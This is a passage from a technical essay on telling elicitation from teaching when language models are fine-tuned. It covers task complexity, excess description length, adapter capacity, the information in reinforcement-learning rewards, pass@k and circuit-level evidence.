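Experiments alone can't show that the untrained counterpart needs a long program, because a failed search doesn't rule out a short one. A theoretical argument can do more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that a program which reads a model's weights becomes self-contained if it also includes a description of those weights. If K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights, and c is a small constant for joining the two programs, then

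C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + c.

Moving the conditional complexity to the left-hand side gives a limit on what any model can contain:

I(T_δ; θ) ≤ K(θ) + c.

For a random network this limit is tiny. Software normally draws the starting weights from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short number called a seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same weights. To print all 7 billion weights of Olmo's untrained counterpart, a program needs only the seed, often 64 bits long, and some code that sets out the architecture and calls the generator. With s for the length of the seed and g for the length of that code,

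I(T_δ; θ_random) ≤ s + g + c.

The right-hand side is perhaps a few thousand bits for any task, almost regardless of the network's size. So if solving word problems takes a self-contained program of a billion bits, a trainer who starts from random weights has to supply nearly a billion bits. For the trained Olmo 3 7B, the same limit is far too high to matter. Compressing its weights with zip saves only about a fifth of their 112 billion bits.

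The argument also covers the network pre-trained on random characters, which a limit on the compute ratio could not exclude. If a second seed generates the characters, the two seeds and the training code are enough to reproduce the final weights. The network therefore contains at most a few thousand bits about any task, even after training on trillions of tokens.

This is the most complete answer to the trivialization objection so far, but it relies on a quantity that nobody can measure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate C(T_δ), because they would have had to find the shortest program that solves word problems without a pre-trained model. Nobody knows a short program that does this, and it is reasonable to assume none exists. Still, their experiments measure only the conditional complexity, so a practical cutoff would have to limit the conditional complexity instead.

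A limit on the conditional complexity fails for easy tasks, because the program can solve them without the model. Python can add two ten-digit numbers in one line, so under a limit of 5,000 bits, every network would count as able to add, including one with random weights. Subtracting the complexity with the model from the complexity without it avoids this mistake, but it caps the score for easy tasks. If addition takes a self-contained program of only 500 bits, even a model that adds perfectly can contain at most 500 bits about it. Task complexity is therefore useful for word problems and translation, where self-contained programs are presumably long, but of little use for skills that a short program can perform.

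### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training data. Suppose a sender has a set of word problems with their answers, a receiver has only the problems, and both have identical copies of the model. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer. Both then train their copies on the answer in exactly the same way, and the sender encodes the next answer using the updated model. They repeat this through the last answer, so the receiver ends up with the same tuned model as the sender. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on all the answers, each measured just before the model trained on that answer.

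Some of those bits do nothing for the model's performance on new problems. One solution might say "altogether" where another says "in total", and no amount of training would let the model predict which. The final model's average loss on test problems, L_test, estimates this unpredictable part. Subtracting it once for each of the n examples gives the excess description length:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*).

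Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on the answer yᵢ to problem xᵢ just before the model trains on it, and θ* is the final weights, after any further passes over the data. Suppose the losses on four answers are 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits, and the final model's test loss is 1.5 bits per answer. The sender transmits 18 bits, of which 4 × 1.5 = 6 are unpredictable, so the model has absorbed 12 bits. An evaluator can calculate this from the training log and a test set, without searching for programs.

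Random labels give a value of about zero. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to encode, so 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The best possible test loss is also 3.32 bits per label, so the difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues' network, which learned random labels for all 50,000 of its training images, stored a lot of information, but none of it helped with new images. In practice, such a network might even get a negative value, because memorizing can make it confidently wrong about new images. In experiments that the paper previews, shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero.

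Excess description length can also be near zero when a tuning run fails, because the model has learned nothing from the data. A low value is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the model's performance also improved a lot. The measure also leaves out the information conveyed by the choice of problems, because the receiver already has them and the sender doesn't need to send them. Choosing 817 problems from ten million, roughly as Ye and colleagues did for *LIMO*, can convey up to about 12,000 bits. Task complexity includes this information because the program has to contain the problems as well as the answers.

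### One example that selects a rule

A single example can make a large difference if the model already has several rules and the example only has to select one. A model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "a simple addition problem" or with "2 × 2". Suppose there are eight such rules, all equally likely, and each leads to a different reply. The trainer's one reply then supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is enough to determine how the model should treat every later problem. If the model had none of the eight rules, it could not learn one from 3 bits. *Bits That Count* reports that in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to bring out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

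*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* argues that a yes-or-no label can supply more than one bit about the rule. This is true of a surprising label but not of labels on average. If one of the eight rules predicts "no" and the other seven predict "yes", a "no" supplies 3 bits because it singles out one rule. A "yes" is much more likely and supplies only about 0.2 bits, so the average is about 0.54. An evaluator who wants to tune with very few labels should therefore choose problems on which the possible rules disagree most.

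### How the curves differ for elicitation and teaching

The same theory predicts that during elicitation, the information the model absorbs per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples show what the trainer wants and later ones add little. During teaching, the theory predicts that this amount first rises and then falls.

A simplified model of teaching explains the rise. Suppose a task has K separate concepts, and a single example of a concept is enough to lower the loss on all later examples of it by Δ bits. If each example comes from a random concept, then after n examples

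EDL ≈ K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

The table applies this to 100 concepts worth 10 bits each. For comparison, it also includes a model that has to make only one 10-bit choice, which the first example determines.

| Training examples | Teaching, bits absorbed per example | Elicitation, bits absorbed per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 0.1 |
| 179 | 2.98 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

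After 10 examples, the model that is learning the concepts has seen at most a tenth of them. Its final test loss is almost as high as its losses during training, so the formula produces a low figure for what it has learned. Each further concept it learns lowers the test loss, and the figure per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples. After that, most examples repeat concepts the model already knows.

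An evaluator who uses a curve's shape doesn't have to choose a number at which elicitation ends, which is an advantage over cutoffs that limit a single quantity. The evaluator could also use the shape to distinguish two models whose accuracy rises in much the same way.

The experiments behind the theory tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The two shapes appeared across these models and tasks. *Bits That Count* adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

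In the most informative experiment, the experimenters first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured it on the target task. This first lesson changed the result from a teaching curve to an elicitation curve and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the experimenters had taught the model the skill, they did not have to guess whether it was there. But the lesson also gave the model general practice with numbers. A control model that first learned an unrelated skill with numbers would show how much of the change came from learning multiplication.

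Learning an answer format can distort the curve. A model that has to learn both the hash marks and the arithmetic may learn the format from the first few examples, so its curve falls at first, as in elicitation, and rises only later. An evaluator who stopped at 50 examples could mistake teaching for elicitation. The paper recommends calculating the loss on the answer tokens alone, which for GSM8K means leaving out the hash marks.

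### How many bits an adapter can hold

A trainer can't supply more information through an adapter than the adapter can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this capacity by training adapters to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, at 11 bits per token, for a total of 704 bits. One random sequence doesn't help predict another, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode a sequence comes from memorization. If the tuned model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, for example, the adapter has stored the other 504.

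On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave a similar estimate for whole language models, which they found can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Tan and colleagues also found that storage depends on where the adapter is placed in the network. With about 37,000 trained numbers, an adapter on the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per number, while one on the other main layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06. Storage was still rising slowly when training stopped, so these figures are lower bounds.

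Pre-training did not increase the capacity. The same adapter stored 2.80 bits per number on a model pre-trained on Wikipedia text and only 0.71 on a random network, but this was because the random network's output weights were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single number that multiplies all the outputs, the random network reached 3.23 bits and the pre-trained one 2.96. As with Englert and Lazić's normalization layers, one badly set scale can make an untrained network look far less capable than it is.

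An adapter's size is therefore a fair upper limit on the information a trainer could have supplied, whatever network it is attached to. A common size of LoRA adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million trained numbers, and Tan and colleagues estimate its capacity at 80 million bits. That is more than twice the 30 million bits that all of MetaMath takes up when compressed, so a good GSM8K score with such an adapter is weak evidence about whether the information came from the model or the trainer. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only a hundred individual weights was enough to recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, those weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, so most of the information must have been in the model already.

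Capacity also raises a question about one of the proposed signs of elicitation. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once the information absorbed exceeds a threshold, which is more than 1 bit per trained number for teaching but only 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation. The teaching threshold is not far below the storage limit that Tan and colleagues measured. But an adapter at the elicitation threshold is at most about 5% full, so a lack of room can't explain why it falls behind. The paper leaves the theoretical basis of the thresholds open. Until someone explains the lower one, evaluators shouldn't assume it holds beyond the models tested so far.

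### Results that depend on the method

The training method affects excess description length even when the data and the final model are practically the same. In the example with four answers, the losses were 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits. With a lower learning rate they might be 8, 7, 6 and 5, because the model improves more slowly on the first pass. If further passes bring the test loss down to the same 1.5 bits per answer, the excess description length is 26 − 6 = 20 bits instead of 18 − 6 = 12. A badly chosen learning rate can therefore make elicitation look more like teaching.

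The paper calls this dependence a feature because some training methods extract information more efficiently than others. That makes sense for research on training methods, but an evaluator wants to know about the starting weights. The evaluator should at least use the same method for every model compared, and could search for the settings that let each model reach the target with the fewest bits.

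Task complexity refers to the shortest program of any kind, so in principle it does not depend on a training method, but estimates of it do. A low estimate is solid evidence that little information is enough, because a working program exists, while a high one, such as SmolLM3's 50 billion bits, may only mean that nobody has found a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a small set of examples with a few trained numbers that set how much each batch of examples changes the model. They ran extensive experiments but did not improve on their earlier results. They leave open whether the earlier programs were already close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

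A program's length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language can alter every program's length by up to a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This amount is negligible for a program of 5 million bits but could be important for one of 4,358 bits, so an evaluator shouldn't attach much meaning to a difference of a few hundred bits between two models.

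### A skill encrypted under a 256-bit key

A more basic problem is that a short program may be impossible to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the procedure that produced it. For example, they trained their adapters on all 395,000 MetaMath exercises but count only the bits in the finished adapter.

An extreme case shows what this omission can hide. Suppose a developer encrypts the weights of the Olmo 3 7B model that scores 67.6% on GSM8K, using a secret 256-bit key, and uses the scrambled bits as the weights of a new network. The new network produces gibberish, but a program that contains the key can decrypt the weights and run the original model. The program needs 256 bits for the key, some code for the decryption and the roughly 3,000 bits of script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use to test an unmodified model. The total could well be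 less than the 4,358 bits used to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. By this measure, the new network already contains almost all the information needed to match the original model's score.

Someone without the key can't recover any of the encrypted information. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and at a billion billion guesses per second, trying half of them would take about 10⁵¹ years. A key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does, so the searcher can't tell when a guess is close. Fine-tuning wouldn't help either, because it relies on small steps that exploit patterns, and the output of a good cipher has none. A trainer would probably do no better with this network than with random weights, and might need as much data and compute as the original pre-training used.

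The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how hard a capability is to reach. A blind search for a 4,358-bit program would be far harder than a blind search for the key, yet Vergara-Browne and colleagues found their program easily. They could take solved exercises from an existing dataset and use the score to tell which ones helped, whereas a search for the key has no score that improves as the guesses get closer.

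Ignoring computation can also make a model appear to contain too little information. A network can learn a board game from random weights by playing against itself for months. The rules, the training code and a few seeds are enough to reproduce its final weights, so by the argument about random networks, it contains almost no information about the game, however well it plays. A short self-contained program can match the network, but it has to repeat the months of training before it can make a move.

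*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) brings computation into the definition of information. It looks for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data within a set running time. The length of that program is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing power can extract. The bits still needed to describe the data given the program count as random. The division between structure and randomness therefore depends on the time limit. The encrypted weights are entirely random to an observer who can't break the cipher, although they contain a complete model for anyone who has the key.

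A limit on running time would fix the board-game case, since a program that has to move within a second can't train a network first. For the encrypted model, the limit also has to cover the search for the program, because decryption with the right key is fast. An evaluator who reports a program of 4,358 bits should therefore also report the data and compute used to find it, and any secret, such as a key, that the search relied on.

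The distinction matters for decisions about releasing a model's weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that if a model contains little information about a dangerous task, releasing its weights does not make the task easier. The board-game network shows that this inference needs a limit on computing time, because weights that save someone months of training can make a task much easier. The converse also fails, because the encrypted network would contain nearly all the information needed for the task, but a thief without the key would gain nothing from its weights.

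## When the training signal is only a reward

Worked examples can contain the skill an evaluator is testing for. Reinforcement learning looks like a clearer case of elicitation, because the model writes its own solutions and the trainer only marks them right or wrong. These marks provide at most one bit of information per attempt, and usually less.

### How many bits the rewards supply

If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one right-or-wrong reward is

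H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. When p is one in a million, a success supplies 20 bits, but almost every attempt fails, so the average is about 0.00002 bits.

The untrained counterpart of Olmo 3 7B would practically never write a correct solution to a word problem, so its rewards would all be zero. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that scored better than the others. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. But a model that can do the sums but writes the hash marks in only one of a million answers would also get no rewards under strict scoring, so a failed run is weak evidence that the model lacked the capability.

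Suppose a run makes three passes over the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, with four attempts per problem on each pass. The rewards for these 90,000 attempts provide at most 90,000 bits. If the model solves 76% of the problems throughout the run, the limit falls to about 72,000 bits.

The answer key also limits how much information training can extract from the reward. Once the problems, starting weights and random seeds are fixed, the run depends only on the correct answers. If each answer could be any of 1,000 equally likely numbers, 7,500 answers contain about 75,000 bits, and training can't extract more than that, however many attempts the model makes.

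These totals are large enough to allow some teaching. The program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K was 4,358 bits long. A trainer can also teach a lot with few bits by using a lot of computation. A network that starts with random weights can learn a board game from wins and losses alone, because even random moves sometimes win, and each improvement makes wins more frequent.

The order of the problems can have a similar effect. Suppose a calculation has ten different steps, and a model gets each right one time in ten. It would solve the whole problem once in 10 billion attempts. If the trainer starts with only the first step and adds another each time the model has mastered the earlier ones, the model succeeds about one time in ten at the start of every stage. By the end it can solve the whole problem, which it almost never did before, although the trainer never gave it a worked answer.

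### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a run of exactly this size on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights. They wanted to find out how small a change to the weights could be and still improve the model's mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each grid of weights W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

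U, Σ and V come from the original weights and describe the two strongest patterns in the grid. Each P is a fixed random two-by-two grid. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

Training just 13 numbers raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits, so however much information the rewards supplied, training added at most 208 bits to the model, plus a few for choosing the best of seven learning rates. That seems too few to contain a method for solving word problems, so the model must have had nearly all of it already. These bits were also easy to find by ordinary training, unlike the 256-bit key to an encrypted model.

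The size of the improvement is less clear. In a separate set of runs, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. Morris and colleagues took the starting scores for these runs from another group's evaluation. If the two starting scores differ because of prompts or answer formats, much of the larger gain may be due to format. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six tests, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

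Smaller models benefited less: training 16 numbers gave a version with 3 billion weights only 29% of the full gain. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform as well, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training may have included similar problems. Alibaba and Meta had already tuned these models to follow instructions, so the results are evidence about the tuned models, not the networks at the end of pre-training.

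The results of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on earlier tuning. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with LoRA to raise the AIME score of a model with only 1.5 billion weights from 7 problems out of 30 to 13. Reproducing the best version costs about $9, but that doesn't include the starting model's earlier training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

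Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning in Morris and colleagues' tests, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120. They explain that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn incidental wording along with the method. With reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the answer, and differences between attempts that don't affect the answer cancel out over many attempts.

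Measurements by Tan and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 examples of three-digit addition, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and accuracy reached between 93.5% and 96% in every run. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. In another task, they planted secret codes that the model could not work out from the question. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, even after 1,536 attempts at a single code, because at most ten were correct. With arbitrary facts like these, rewards can strengthen only what the model already produces fairly often.

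### One problem, random rewards and wrong rewards

Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning can work, in some settings, with a single training problem. If the answer is one of 1,000 numbers, the rewards in the whole run supply at most 10 bits. Choosing the problem from a pool of 1,000 could add another 10. Any broad improvement on other problems must therefore come almost entirely from the original model and the computation done during training.

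Random rewards give no information about which answers are correct, but they can also raise scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

One suspicion is that Qwen's training data included MATH500 problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a more recent test, neither model completed any problem word for word. Rewarding a common wrong answer also raised Qwen's MATH500 score.

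The training method may explain how a meaningless reward brings out a memorized answer. GRPO limits how far an update can push a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its previous value. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit matters. Random updates then tend to make likely tokens likelier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this mechanism and attributes the gains to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

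Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to rule out memorization. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random ones gave at most small, unstable gains. But the correct rewards in this test rose as the answer got closer to the true value, so each could supply more than the one bit that a right-or-wrong reward can.

A memorized answer was in the model before tuning, so even a contaminated test can reveal something latent. But this is like Kevin memorizing the labels of the vases on the table, and it isn't the capability the evaluator was asking about.

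More recent results suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose using random rewards to test for hidden ability. They trained versions of OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3 7B, on newly generated word problems. Neither correct nor random rewards helped versions from early in pre-training. At the end of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems, and correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points but random ones by only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of midtraining, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points. Olmo 3 7B showed a similar pattern, but the large gains from random rewards appeared later in midtraining.

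Random rewards worked even when the questions were nonsense. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A later version of OLMo 2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from the rewards or the questions, so this is a very clear case of elicitation.

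Random rewards are an unreliable test, though. Across twelve midtraining versions of OLMo 2, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. A version that fails to improve may still have the ability. An evaluator who keeps the best of 32 runs is also using the test answers to choose, which adds at most 5 bits of information.

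### What a model can solve in many attempts

The 79.5-point gain from correct rewards is harder to classify. The model may have already been able to solve those problems occasionally, or it may have learned how. One way to find out is to give the original model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

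1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 72% chance of falling within 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

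Training can improve a model's results on a single attempt while worsening them over many attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds such losses concentrated on problems that the original model rarely solves. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so training seldom has a success to reinforce.

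Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k throughout. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve. The researchers trained a Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the original solved 77. After supervised fine-tuning on the same training problems instead, the model solved 73.

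The net gain of four comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur about 11% of the time, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Zhai and colleagues also found that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already used.

Other methods add more than a reward. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), the trainer gives hints at difficult steps and later withdraws them. The trained models beat the original models at every k tested, though the gap narrowed as k grew. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Hints supply information about the solution, and a curriculum can make rewards frequent enough to learn from, so neither result would contradict Yue and colleagues' findings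 about ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Random tokens and unlimited attempts

Pass@k has its own trivialization problem. With unlimited attempts, UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks every token at random, will write the solution to any problem. So will any language model that gives every token some probability. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition gives every such model the same boundary, and no training could widen it. Their experiments avoid the problem by stopping at 64 attempts.

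A limit on k is therefore essential. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would succeed with an astronomically large k, but reply that their original models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts. UNIFORM would need about 10²⁵⁰ attempts to write a particular 50-token solution, so any feasible limit excludes it.

But a limit on attempts that rules out success from random tokens can still allow success from random answers. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would solve about 12% of the problems within 128 attempts and 64% within 1,024. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. On the AIME they found it for 5 of 6 problems, which is reassuring, but the sample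 is very small. Programming tasks are less vulnerable to guessing, because a random guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

An evaluator can also compare the number of successes with chance. In 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, random guessing would succeed about once, so a single success means little. Ten successes would occur by chance less than once in a million sets of 1,024 attempts. Since models give some numbers more often than others, the evaluator can estimate chance more fairly by marking the model's answers to one problem against the answer key for another.

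Even a success rate well above chance may be of little use to someone who can't check the answers. Picking the correct attempt out of 1,024 takes up to 10 bits per problem, or about 13,000 bits for the whole GSM8K test, which is three times the length of the program for Olmo 3 32B. Harding and Sharadin treat more reliable success as stronger evidence of an ability, but they allow a lower threshold for harmful abilities, where a single success may be concerning.

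## Looking for the mechanism inside the network

An evaluator can apply all the measures described so far without knowing how the network reaches its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations inside networks, and their work suggests a cutoff based on what the network contained before tuning rather than on how much tuning it needed. Under this cutoff, fine-tuning reveals a capability if the tuned model succeeds by using a mechanism the network already had, and confers one if tuning had to build the mechanism.

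Two networks that work in the same way would then get the same verdict, however much pre-training each had. Rescaling a pair of weights would not change the verdict either, because the same parts of the network would still perform the same functions.

### Circuits, probes, pruning and patching

A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input, change. In a transformer, each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and many neurons, which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of these parts, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges, that carries out a task.

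A probe is a small model trained to read a particular fact from the activations. If a probe finds the number 96 in the activations for the problem about Beth's cookies before the network has written any of its solution, the information is available inside the network, though the network may not use it. Pruning removes parts of the network or sets them to zero, which shows what the network can do without them.

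Activation patching is a more direct test of what a part of the network does. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks how the answer changes. Suppose Beth bakes eight batches instead of four in a second problem, so each person gets 12 cookies instead of 6. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer from 6 to 12, that head probably carries information about the number of cookies.

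### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues used small networks whose original skills they knew. They built some by compiling a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They say a network has a capability if a linear probe on some layer gives the right answer for every relevant input. Such a probe can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Under this definition, a network can have a capability that its output does not show.

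In the main experiment, a network learned in pre-training to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Jain and colleagues then tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a's and adding 1. This shortcut correctly gives 3 for "aabbb", but for "aaabb" it gives 4 instead of 2. Because it works on only some strings, counting a's is a weakly relevant capability. Similarly, spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant to continuing a film review in the same tone, because "definitely not bad" can be praise. Recognizing the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant because it works for every review.

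Pre-training affected whether the network relied on the shortcut or learned to count b's. When only 0.1% of the counting exercises in pre-training required counting b's, the tuned network generally did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When 10% or more did, it learned to count b's in any string, as long as some of the tuning strings broke the pattern. Its accuracy on b had not been high before tuning, so Jain and colleagues accept that it learned this skill during tuning, with help from what it had learned in pre-training.

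They use "wrapper" to mean the small change that tuning adds on top of an old capability. Tuning had made the network poor at counting a's. To find the wrapper, they searched for the neurons whose removal most improved this skill. After tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and reduced accuracy at counting b's. A linear probe could usually still recover the number of a's from the tuned network, but less well when the learning rate was higher and the network had only a weakly relevant capability before tuning.

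Brief retraining also brought the old skill back. Networks with a strongly relevant capability counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one after about 3,000. A comparison network trained to count b's from the start took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. Networks with a strongly relevant capability therefore needed 78% to 98% fewer steps than the comparison network, while those with a weakly relevant one needed only about 33% fewer.

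Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that write children's stories. They tuned one model to avoid plot twists until only 12% of its stories had one. A second model, which had never seen twists in pre-training, also started at 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the second's. By 3,000 steps the first model had lost its advantage, at 75% compared with 81% for the second.

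These results are good evidence that tuning can hide a skill while leaving its mechanism almost intact, as refusal training may do. They are weaker evidence that a tuned model's success reveals the skill an evaluator has in mind. If every string in the tuning data has one more b than a's, a network can get the number of b's by counting the a's and adding 1. It would pass a test with the same pattern even though it can't count b's, so the test needs inputs on which likely shortcuts fail.

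### The same circuit before and after tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking in a larger language model, Meta's Llama-7B. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F", and then asked what one box contained. Guessing among the seven objects would score 14%.

They used a form of patching to trace which heads affected the answer, then which heads affected those heads, and so on. They dropped the heads that contributed little, which left a circuit of 72 heads. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average value. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

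| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | chat conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 1%. The heads also had the same roles in all four models. Some found the position of the right object in the list, others passed the position on, and a last group fetched the object from there. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the tuned model's level. Llama-7B could evidently use the improved signals without any change to its weights.

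Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning improved an existing mechanism. The evidence for this task is convincing, but Llama-7B already answered two thirds of the questions correctly, so few people would have said it lacked the ability. The circuit is also only part of the mechanism, since they left all the neurons in place.

A separate search in the arithmetic-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 and about 100 more. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Tuning therefore conferred part of the improvement if adding heads counts as building a mechanism, but none of it if only a new method counts. An evaluator has to decide how finely to describe a mechanism before judging whether the tuned model uses the same one as the original.

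### Abilities that appear under intervention first

The entity-tracking model showed its ability before tuning. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for abilities that ordinary prompts missed. They trained small image generators on images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images.

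With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Park and colleagues also changed the generator's internal representation of the prompt by adding or subtracting the components for concepts such as blue. From about 6,000 steps, this produced small blue circles in every run. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt, such as by raising its blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green, began to work at about the same point in training.

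Neither method worked until about 6,000 steps, so the interventions could not draw the circles by themselves. They needed something that the generator had only just learned. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing module from a finished generator into earlier versions. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point in training, which suggests that the later steps mainly connected the prompt to an ability that was already there.

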